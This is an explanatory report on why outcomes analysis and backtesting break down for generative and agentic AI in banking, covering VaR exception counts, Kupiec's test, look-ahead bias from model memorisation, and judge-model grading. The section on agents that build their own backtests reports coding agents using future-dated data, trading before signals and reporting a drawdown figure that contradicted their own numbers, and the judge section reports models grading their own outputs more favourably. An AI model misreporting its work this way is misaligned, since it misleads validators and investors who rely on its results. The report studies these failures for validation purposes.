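# Why backtesting and outcomes analysis fail for generative and agentic AI systems, and what can replace them

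## How backtesting works and what it requires

Banks use quantitative models to value positions, measure risk and decide how much capital to hold. Model validation independently checks whether these models perform as intended and where their limits lie. US banking agencies divide it into three parts: a review of the model's design, monitoring of the model in use, and outcomes analysis. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies in April 2026, defines outcomes analysis as work that "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". Backtesting is a form of outcomes analysis in which a validator compares a model's past forecasts, or the forecasts it would have made at the time, with the results that followed.

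The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which this text replaced, was more specific about backtesting. It required a test period "not used in model development" and a comparison at the same frequency as the forecast, so that a one-day forecast is compared with a one-day result.

Backtesting was developed for models that output a number. A generative system produces text or other content instead. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as looking up an account, writing to a customer and issuing a refund. Firms now use both, though the 2026 guidance excludes them, and backtesting works poorly on them. The reasons are easiest to see by comparison with a case where it works well, such as a bank's daily forecast of its trading losses.

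### The daily loss limit and the count of exceptions

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of 10 million dollars, it is forecasting a 1% chance of losing more than 10 million the next day. The model calculates this figure each evening from the bank's positions and past price movements. By the following evening, the bank knows what it made or lost. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception.

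One exception proves very little, because even an accurate model should have some, so backtesting relies on the number of exceptions over a period. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, maintains international capital standards that include the *Internal models approach*. *Internal models approach* counts exceptions over the latest twelve months, or 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period, which is 1% of the trading days.

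The number of exceptions places the bank in one of three zones. Zero to four is green and has no consequence, five to nine is yellow (amber in the current text), and ten or more is red. The number also determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in green, rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and is 2.00 in red, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

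The boundaries come from the binomial distribution. If days are independent and the true chance of an exception each day is p, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250, times p to the power k, times (1 − p) to the power 250 − k. With p at 1%, a bank has five or fewer exceptions 95.88% of the time. The yellow zone starts at five because that is the first count at which this cumulative probability reaches 95%, and the red zone starts at ten, where it reaches 99.99%.

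The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the same probabilities for models that are wrong. The figures below are grouped by zone, and "coverage" is the share of days on which the loss stays within the limit.

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
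| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage breaches its limit twice as often as it should, yet it falls in the green zone about 44% of the time. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, they would catch the 98% model in 88% of years but also reject an accurate one in 46%. The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low.

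In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basel Committee conceded that tests of this kind have limited power to separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. It argued that a clear but imperfect rule is still better than pure judgement or a standard with no incentives. It also put the burden of proof in the yellow zone on the bank, which must show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier.

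If a bank's limit is meant to cover 99% of days but really covers only 97%, the figure it reports is about 20% too low, assuming normally distributed results. The 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, while the 97th lies only 1.88 away.

### Kupiec's test

The zones are a supervisory rule. For a formal test of the same count, validators commonly turn to Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. The test compares two explanations of the exceptions that occurred: that the true rate is the one the bank claims, and that it is the one observed. With T days, x exceptions and a claimed rate p, the statistic is

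LR = 2 × [ (T − x) × ln( (1 − x/T) / (1 − p) ) + x × ln( (x/T) / p ) ]

LR is zero when the observed rate equals the claimed rate, and it grows as the difference between them increases in either direction. If the model is accurate and the sample is long enough, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A validator working at the 5% level therefore rejects the model when LR is above 3.84.

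Suppose a bank has 7 exceptions in 250 days. The observed rate is 0.028. The first term is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99), or −4.46. The second is 7 × ln(2.8), or 7.21. They add up to 2.75, and doubling gives an LR of about 5.5, so the validator rejects. With 6 exceptions the statistic is about 3.6 and the model survives. (Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, gives eight as the common threshold for a year of 255 days, but the formula rejects at seven there as well.)

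Kupiec's test is no better than the Basel zones at detecting an inaccurate model. On the Basel probabilities, a model with 98% coverage has six exceptions or fewer in 76% of years, so the test misses it about three times in four. The test is better at detecting a model with 97% coverage. Campbell cites Kupiec's figures of a 65% chance of detection with one year of data and roughly 90% with two. But a normal approximation suggests that detecting the 98% model 90% of the time, with false alarms held to 5%, would take about 1,200 trading days, or nearly five years. Few banks will have left their model unchanged for that long.

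Six exceptions in 250 days would not fail Kupiec's test, but under the rule they raised JP Morgan's capital multiplier in 2025. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *JP Morgan’s VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* that the bank had two exceptions in the first quarter of 2025, after two in the quarter before. Two more followed by the end of June. According to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*, the sixth exception in nine months lifted the multiplier above its minimum for the first time since 2022.

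The count also leaves out the size and timing of exceptions. The losses in the first four of those exceptions were 108%, 262%, 154% and 115% of VaR, but each added one to the total. Four exceptions in a row leave a bank in the green zone, but Campbell argues that they may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, because they suggest that the model reacts too slowly to changing markets.

An accurate VaR model must produce exceptions at the right rate and with no pattern in their timing. One check on timing compares the exception rate on days just after an exception with the rate on all other days. Campbell describes a 5% VaR whose exception rate is right on average, but is 20% on the day after an exception and 4.2% on other days. Even with a difference that large, the check detected the pattern in only 56% of simulated one-year samples.

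Clustering also affects the probabilities above, because they all assume independent days. The Basel Committee noted in 1996 that when markets shift abruptly, a bank can have many exceptions in a short time for a single reason. Ten such exceptions provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Statisticians describe this loss of information using the effective sample size, which is the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would carry as much information as the actual data. For a bank in a crisis year, it may be far below 250.

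### Scoring a forecast

A validator can detect a flawed model more often with the same 250 days of data by testing more of each day's forecast distribution. In one of Campbell's simulations, a test that sorted each day's result into four bands of that distribution detected a crude constant-volatility model 33.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for Kupiec's test. The gain was smaller for a better model, from 11.8% to 14.8%.

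A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast by comparing it with the observed result. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts score best on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this condition using S(P, Q), the average reward for forecasting the distribution P when results follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) is at least as large as S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P is Q. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to 1952. In the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed it into a principled way of assessing probabilistic forecasts, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

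Some sensible-looking formulas do not qualify because they reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a lender believes that a borrower has a 30% chance of default, and let x be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. Under the quadratic penalty, (forecast − x)², the lender who announces 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Announcing either 10% or 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference, |forecast − x|, the expected penalty is 0.42 for announcing 30% but only 0.30 for announcing that default is impossible.

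Proper scoring rules exist for loss limits as well. For a 99% limit, the usual penalty is 0.01 times the unused margin if the day's loss stays within the limit, and 0.99 times the excess if it doesn't. With a limit of 10 million dollars, the penalty is about 0.8 for a loss of 10.8 million and about 16 for a loss of 26.2 million, although each counts as one exception under the Basel rules. A day with no loss has a penalty of 0.1. A bank that reported an enormous limit every day would never have an exception, but it would incur a penalty each day for the unused margin.

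Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both forecast exactly the same situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. If a validator compares a risk model that ran through a calm year with one that ran through a crash, the first may score better even if it is the worse model.

### Six conditions

Weak as it is, the VaR backtest does tell a supervisor something about the model. It can do so because of features of the setting that are easy to overlook as long as they are present:

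1. The developers built the model without the results that now test it.
2. Each output has an observable result that settles how good it was.
3. The result measures what the model's users care about.
4. The result would have been the same whatever the model's output had been.
5. Results arrive promptly, and they arrive for all cases.
6. There are many comparable cases, and they all come from one unchanged system.

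VaR easily meets the first of these requirements, since the next day's loss does not yet exist when the bank records its forecast. The one-day horizon also makes the outcome available promptly. Supervisors have had to write rules to secure some of the others. For example, a bank might fail to produce a profit figure for a day with a large loss, so the Basel Committee's current rule counts any day without a profit figure or a VaR as an exception.

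Most of the effort in backtesting value-at-risk (VaR) has gone into choosing which trading result to compare it with. VaR describes what could happen to a fixed portfolio, but traders buy and sell all day, and the bank also earns fees. In 1996 the Basel Committee discussed the complaint that these "contaminate" the trading outcome. Trading during the day can cause an exception (a loss larger than the VaR) that has nothing to do with the model, and steady fee income can hide an exception that would have revealed a flaw in it. Over ten days the portfolio changes so much that the comparison would mean little, so the Committee's backtest uses a one-day VaR, even though the capital rule at the time used a ten-day one.

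Banks now have to run the comparison twice, once with the actual result and once with a hypothetical one. The actual result includes the day's trading but leaves out fees and commissions. The bank calculates the hypothetical result by revaluing the previous evening's positions at the new day's prices, as if it had left them unchanged. The larger of the two exception counts determines the zone.

The hypothetical figure also keeps the forecast from influencing the loss used to test it. A trading desk that sees a high VaR in the evening may cut its positions the next morning, which changes the actual loss. Holding the portfolio fixed removes this effect by estimating what would have happened if nobody had acted. The bank can do this easily because market prices are still available for positions it no longer holds. There is no comparable source for the reply a customer would have sent to a message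 an AI agent never wrote.

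## Historical tests of models that already know the history

A backtest requires a model built without the results used to test it, and language models often fail this condition. Developers train them on news, company filings, market commentary and much other text, up to a date called the training cutoff. If a bank asks such a model to forecast 2018 share prices as an investor at the time would have, the training text probably already covers what happened. The error caused by using information that was not available on the date being tested is called look-ahead bias.

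### How recall passes for a forecast

Training adjusts a model's billions of parameters until it predicts the next word of its training text well. That text includes many articles from 2019 and later that describe how Nvidia's shares moved in 2018, and each one slightly changes the parameters. Suppose a tester then gives the model Nvidia's prices up to June 2018 and asks whether to buy. Nothing in the prompt dates from after June, so a check of the input data finds no fault. But the model computes its answer with parameters that the later articles helped to set, and seeing "Nvidia" and "2018" together makes it more likely to give an answer that fits those articles. The model may well add a plausible rationale about momentum, and the tester records the answer as a correct forecast.

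Glasserman and Lin (2023) were among the first to study the problem, in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. One of their examples is a neutral headline announcing that Google will publish its third-quarter 2019 earnings the next day. A model trained on later text may call the headline bad news because the earnings turned out to be poor, or good news because Google did well in 2019 generally. Glasserman and Lin call the second error the distraction effect.

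To see which effect was larger, they had GPT-3.5 rate about 311,000 headlines and simulated buying shares on good news and selling on bad. They did this once with the original headlines and once with the company names replaced by a nonsense word. If recall of later returns had been the main influence, hiding the names should have reduced profits on dates within the training period. Profits rose instead, especially for large companies. A model's general knowledge of a company can evidently lower a backtest's results as well as raise them, so a validator can't correct for the problem by subtracting a standard percentage.

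Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for forecasts that skill could not explain. They gave Meta's Llama 2 model the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, though it did not exist when the calls took place. They also asked the model to predict the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, which researchers usually treat as unpredictable. Tests like these can prove that later information leaked into a model's forecasts, but finding no leak would not prove that there was none.

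*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows formally that scoring more forecasts does not help. The tester wants forecasts from a model trained only on text from before the test date, but has forecasts from a model trained on later text as well. If the training text contained the outcome, a correct forecast may reflect either skill or recall. A wrong forecast is no more informative, because the model may have memorized the outcome but be imitating a forecaster who does not know it.

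### Telling the model to ignore what came later

Many testers instruct the model to use only information from before a certain date, but this leaves its parameters unchanged. Sarkar and Vafa's prompt already contained such an instruction, and without it 12.2% of answers mentioned COVID-19. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before that date and 98.0% of quarters after it. Accuracy fell to 40% after October 2023, the model's real training cutoff, though that figure can rest on only a few quarters. The similar accuracy before and after 2010 is enough to show that the instruction had no effect.

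A tester might instead ask the model which outcomes it already knows and drop those from the backtest. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tried this with 2,226 dated facts about US economic data, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. They first asked the model to pick each value from a short list. Excluding facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, GPT-5 got 76% right, compared with about 27% for guessing. They then listed every option twice, once marked as known and once as a guess. GPT-5 marked only 38% of its answers as known, and it still got 61% of the others right. For example, it marked its answer for Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as a guess, but picked the correct $55.51 from four values.

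Removing the facts that GPT-5 reports as already known therefore does little to keep recalled answers out of a backtest. Its accuracy on the remaining facts from before its knowledge cutoff was 75%, compared with 33% on facts from after the cutoff. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, its rate of reporting prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A bank that relied on those reports would have recorded almost every recalled answer as a genuine prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported prior knowledge more often when given a date, but its accuracy also barely changed.

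### Hiding names and dates

Glasserman and Lin proposed removing company names because a model that cannot tell which company a text is about should be unable to recall what happened to that company. Later work found that models can often infer the name. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of cases, and in 61% when product names were also removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call from the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still gave the correct company, quarter and year. It also identified every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

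Even if the model can't name the company, a description of closed shops and broken supply chains may suggest 2020. A tester can mask more details, but this removes information that a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would need. Sarkar and Vafa point out, for example, that "slow and steady" may mean different things for a manufacturer and a technology firm.

### Training a model only on the past

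A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before the period under test. This removes look-ahead bias, provided that nobody selected the text with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa describe a news archive that covers only firms that survived. Small firms that did badly would be missing from it, and a model trained on it would be too optimistic about small firms.

The main obstacle is that training a new model of commercial size for every test date is far too expensive, so the existing point-in-time models are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same dated facts. All scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their training cutoffs, so they had hardly retained even the earlier facts. A bank that backtests one of these models learns little about the much larger model it intends to use.

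Point-in-time models can still help estimate how large the bias is. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by He and co-authors, who used such models and a much larger conventional one to predict next-day share returns from news. They compared the models by Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the interest rate on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The two kinds of model had similar ratios, and they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. This finding may not extend to longer forecasts, because one day's price movement probably leaves much less trace in later text than a company's rise over ten years.

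### Subtracting what the model remembers

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, leave the model as it is and try to cancel its memory while it writes. Their method, FINCAD, runs the model twice for each word of the answer. The first run has the full prompt, with the company, the date and the financial data. The second leaves out the financial data and adds an instruction designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. Each run gives every possible next word a score, and FINCAD combines the two:

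adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" scores 2.0 and "hold" scores 1.5 when the model is given the data, but they score 3.0 and 1.0 when it relies on memory alone. With α at 1, "buy" falls to 1.0 and "hold" rises to 2.0, so the model becomes more likely to hold. FINCAD sets α separately for each company and date, with a high value when the model is unusually confident about that date compared with other dates for the same company. This is meant to separate memory of a particular outcome from a general belief, such as the belief that Nvidia is a strong company.

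Li and colleagues tested FINCAD on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model traded five large stocks from 2010 to 2020 and again in 2025, after every model's cutoff. FINCAD reduced 2010–2020 returns the most for Starling-7B, by 67.1% on average. The next table covers Qwen2.5-14B, whose returns fell by 45.4% on average, and shows final portfolio values in thousands of dollars, from a starting value of 100.

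| Stock, 2010–2020 | Buy and hold | Model alone | Model with FINCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

The uncorrected model trailed buy-and-hold on all five stocks. These included Nvidia, where it multiplied the initial investment almost elevenfold, so even that gain does not show skill.

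A lower return does not prove that FINCAD removed only memory, since anything that makes a model trade badly would also lower it. The results for Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-14B hardly changed in 2025, when there should have been little memory to remove. This is reassuring, although the method is built to switch itself off when the model is unsure. Some returns rose, which is harder to explain as the removal of hindsight. Llama-3.1-8B's average return for 2010–2020 rose by 26.5%, mostly because of Apple, and Phi-4's rose by 21% on a set of six smaller companies. Li and colleagues ran each test with one random seed, so some of this is probably noise.

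Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio in each period and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order. FINCAD raised the agreement from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding names lowered it to 0.547, and a stricter instruction not to use later knowledge lowered it to 0.482. Because they tested only eleven models and one later year, they present these figures as descriptive. They acknowledge that FINCAD removes only part of the bias and that there is no true answer for checking how much. FINCAD also needs the model's internal word scores, which a bank does not receive from a commercial service that returns only text.

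### Testing for memorised answers

Membership inference estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually from how easily the model predicts its words. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan use such a score to check a whole set of forecasts for recall. If the forecasts are more accurate where the score is higher, recall is contributing to the accuracy.

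MemGuard-Alpha was meant to go further by filtering out individual trading signals that came from the model's memory. Roy and colleagues reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for it in March 2026 but have since withdrawn the result. They had subtracted trading costs from the rival strategies' returns but not from their own. They had also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of roughly 4.5.

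Their revised study, which covers seven models and 50 large US companies, shows why the filter doesn't work. The membership scores mostly reflected general differences between the models. The newer models in the study have later cutoffs, and they also predict almost any text better than the older ones do. For a fixed date, the best scores therefore appeared to identify almost perfectly which models had that date in their training data, with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's typical score, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

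In the corrected trading test, the best version of the filter had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for the unfiltered signals. Simply dropping the weakest model gave 0.38. The study had 277 trading days of signals and, by its own estimate, would need about 862 to establish a difference of the size observed.

### Waiting for events after the cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a reliable test of forecasting ability has to use events after the model's training cutoff. Benhenda's *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) notes that backtested returns often collapse at the cutoff. The developer's stated cutoff is usually a cautious start date for a test. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the quarter its developer stated, while Llama-3.3-70B's ended in mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff, so a tester would have to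 measure it.

The cost of this remedy is time. Suppose a strategy earns an average of μ a year above cash, with a standard deviation of σ. Its annual Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. After T years the standard error of the average return is σ/√T, so the t-statistic, which measures how far the average lies from zero in standard errors, is roughly

t = μ ÷ (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Analysts commonly ask for a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a return as more than luck. After four years, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a t-statistic of about 2 on average, so it has only about an even chance of passing. The last column below gives the time needed for an 80% chance, assuming that returns are independent and normally distributed.

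| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Developers now replace their models within months. After six months, the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has an average t-statistic of 0.7 and about a one in ten chance of passing. The replacement model will usually have a later cutoff, so its training text may cover the months the bank spent waiting. Testing many strategies over a short period adds the risk of a false pass. If a bank tries 20 independent strategies with no merit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will reach a t-statistic of 2.

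Some researchers run a long historical test and use the few months after the model's training cutoff to confirm it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject this because in a small sample, real skill and undetected recall produce results that look the same. Sarkar and Vafa add that one period may be easier to predict than another. Nvidia's shares rose almost fourteenfold in Li and colleagues' 2010–2020 test and by 37% in 2025, so a model's returns would have fallen between the two periods even without look-ahead bias.

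### Agents that build their own backtests

Look-ahead bias can also enter a backtest in the older way, through data from the wrong date or trades in the wrong order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents and found that only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically.

Agents can now write backtests, and *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how well they do it. It gave four coding agents ten tasks, with three attempts at each. A language model played an investor with a trading strategy in mind and revealed the strategy's details only when asked. The agent had to find its own market data, use nothing from after a stated date, write the backtest and report the results. Programs then checked the files it delivered.

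None of the 120 attempts passed. The agent built the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of them. In 15 of those it also used only data from before the stated date, and in 14 it also made every trade after the signal for it. No agent supplied a record of trades that reproduced its reported returns. The simulated investor still approved 35 attempts.

Fifteen of the approved attempts used data from after the stated date or traded before their signals. In another approved case, the reported maximum loss from peak was 18.96%, but the agent's own figures showed 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

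Agents had only 300 seconds for each turn and ran out of time in 70% of turns. One agent that kept a memory between attempts and received detailed feedback passed all ten tasks, after a median of about 35 attempts per task. Even so, the approvals suggest that a validator who receives a backtest from an agent should recompute its results from the trades and check the date of every input, because a convincing report is weak evidence that the results or the dates are right.

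### What can still be tested

Some tasks are safe to test on old material. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. Extracting a company's name or a revenue figure from a 2015 filing passes this test, but judging the filing's tone or listing its main risks does not.

Records that never reached the public web should also carry less risk than share prices, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recall prominent stocks better than obscure ones. But a model that assesses a restaurant's loan application from 2019 may still draw on what it learned in training about the pandemic in 2020.

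Forecasts of events that have not happened yet avoid the problem. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) made this case and tested GPT-4 against human forecasters in a live tournament. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluated models' estimates of economic indicators before the official figures came out. The tester records a dated question and the model's probability, waits for the result and applies a proper scoring rule, as with any other forecaster.

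Such a test can be much quicker than one based on trading returns because its precision depends on the number of independent questions, not the number of years. Suppose a model answers 55% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The standard error over n independent questions is about 0.5/√n, so with 400 questions the model would on average score two standard errors above guessing. A bank could collect that many answers in a few months if it asked about enough different events. Questions that all depend on the same interest rate decision would count as far fewer independent questions.

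## Text without a correct answer, and judges in place of results

A tester can score a forecast of an interest rate decision as soon as the central bank announces it. Much of the text that banks now generate has no such outcome to be scored against. According to BMO's *Aura* (2026), the Canadian bank has launched an assistant that collects information from internal systems and drafts commentary for commercial credit submissions, which underwriters then review.

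Suppose a system of this kind writes a memo about a restaurant chain that wants to borrow 5 million dollars. The memo gives last year's revenue, cites the terms of an existing loan, names rising rents as the main risk, mentions the finance director's departure in one sentence and recommends approval. A validator can score the revenue figure against a ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer or observed result. There is no ground truth for the memo's emphasis on rents, and learning whether the chain eventually repays or defaults won't provide one.

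### Checking the facts

A validator can compare a memo's figures and citations with the source documents. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for investment memos, which resemble credit memos. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies from official filings, and a program split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each one against the same filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers examined 200 of the claims the program marked as contradicted and agreed with the program on 188.

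A validator who knows only the error rate per claim can't tell how many memos need correcting, because errors may cluster. If errors were independent, a memo with n claims, each wrong with probability p, would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. DeepSeek's memos had about 48 claims each and a p of 1.17%, so the formula gives 43%, close to the observed 40%. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 63 claims and a p of 1.77% give 68%, but only 37% of its memos had an error, and those averaged three errors each. In 132 of 402 cases, Codex wrote that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had, and one memo on Home Depot repeated this error in three sections.

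Fact-checking also leaves part of a memo untested. Between 8% and 19% of the claims could not be directly fact-checked, and another 5% to 11% could not be confirmed or refuted from the filings. Because the program checked only the claims in each memo, it could not find risks that the memo left out.

### Where experts disagree

Experienced credit officers would have to judge whether the memo should have said more about the finance director, and they may not agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) had people rate five models' answers about the annual reports of large US technology companies. The raters agreed only modestly on qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity.

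Disagreement of this kind limits how accurate any grader can appear. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports and chose the better one. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, when tossing coins would have produced 50%. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each expert finds it independently with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

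a² + (1 − a)² = 0.58

and a is 0.7. Even a grader that was always right would then match an individual expert only 70% of the time. The language model that graded the same reports matched 68%.

That is weak evidence that the model was nearly perfect. The study had only ten pairs, and the 95% interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. A model that shared the experts' prejudices could also match them more than 70% of the time without being right. If the experts value different things, there is no correct answer for a to measure.

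The result also depends on which experts count as the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 96% of memos are sound, a grader that passes every memo agrees with the experts 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

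kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0. In one of the medical studies, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

### What a default reveals about a memo

Suppose 10% of a bank's memos are bad. Loans approved on sound memos default 2% of the time, and loans approved on bad memos default 4% of the time. If a loan defaults, the probability that its memo was bad is

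0.10 × 0.04 ÷ (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 18%

If a loan defaults, the memo behind it was still probably sound. If the borrower repays, the probability that the memo was bad falls only from 10% to 9.8%. The bank may wait years to learn either result, and it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

Proper scoring rules do not solve the problem, because they need a probability and an outcome. If the memo states a probability of default, the bank should score that number over many loans. But two memos that both state 3% would receive the same score even if one cited a guarantee from the parent company that did not exist.

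### How judge models compare with experts

The main substitute for results is expert opinion. Experts label a sample of memos, and a language model, called the judge model, grades every memo. The judge costs little per memo, but its errors do not simply average out across memos.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) lists common biases in judges. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. It may also reward confident but invented references, which would be a serious fault in a credit memo. The paper recommends checking facts separately from style and treating the judge as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth".

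*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such biases at the payments company Visa. Five models explained the risks of different types of merchant, then graded all the explanations out of 10. Their grades averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payments experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.1 graded its own 0.33 points lower. Hiding the models' names reduced these differences by about a quarter.

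In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, grade AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Its marks for style and language were roughly the same as the human examiners'. On legal substance, it marked every answer higher than the examiners did, barely separated good answers from poor ones, and missed many of the weaknesses they had found. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on human rights cases. Agreement (kappa) was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and these figures were unreliable because the comparison used only 30 documents.

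Other studies found that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and three judges marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each criterion on a detailed list. Kappa was 0.589 between the two experts and ranged from 0.535 to 0.605 between the judges and the experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an expert panel scored diagnoses, which a group of judge models and a second human panel then rescored. On the quality of reasoning, the first panel's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the judges' scores and 0.44 with the second panel's. However, the second panel rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the judges.

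One likely reason for the difference is how specific the question is. A judge is more reliable when checking whether an answer mentions a particular clause than when grading a whole legal argument. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge that recognises a complete answer may still miss an unsafe one.

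### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 memos and flags 6% as having a serious fault. Sensitivity is the share of faulty memos that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound memos that it passes. The flags include both faulty memos that the judge caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

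Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for uses such as screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the estimate is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or 3.9%. If the specificity is really 95%, the estimate falls to 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3%.

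| Specificity | Estimated share of faulty memos |
|---|---|
| 99% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 5.1% |
| 97% | 3.9% |
| 96% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 0% |

The estimate depends so heavily on specificity because most memos are sound. At 97% specificity, about 290 of the judge's 600 flags are on sound memos, and at 95% about 490 are. Sensitivity matters much less, because with specificity at 97%, raising sensitivity from 75% to 85% lowers the estimate only from 4.2% to 3.7%.

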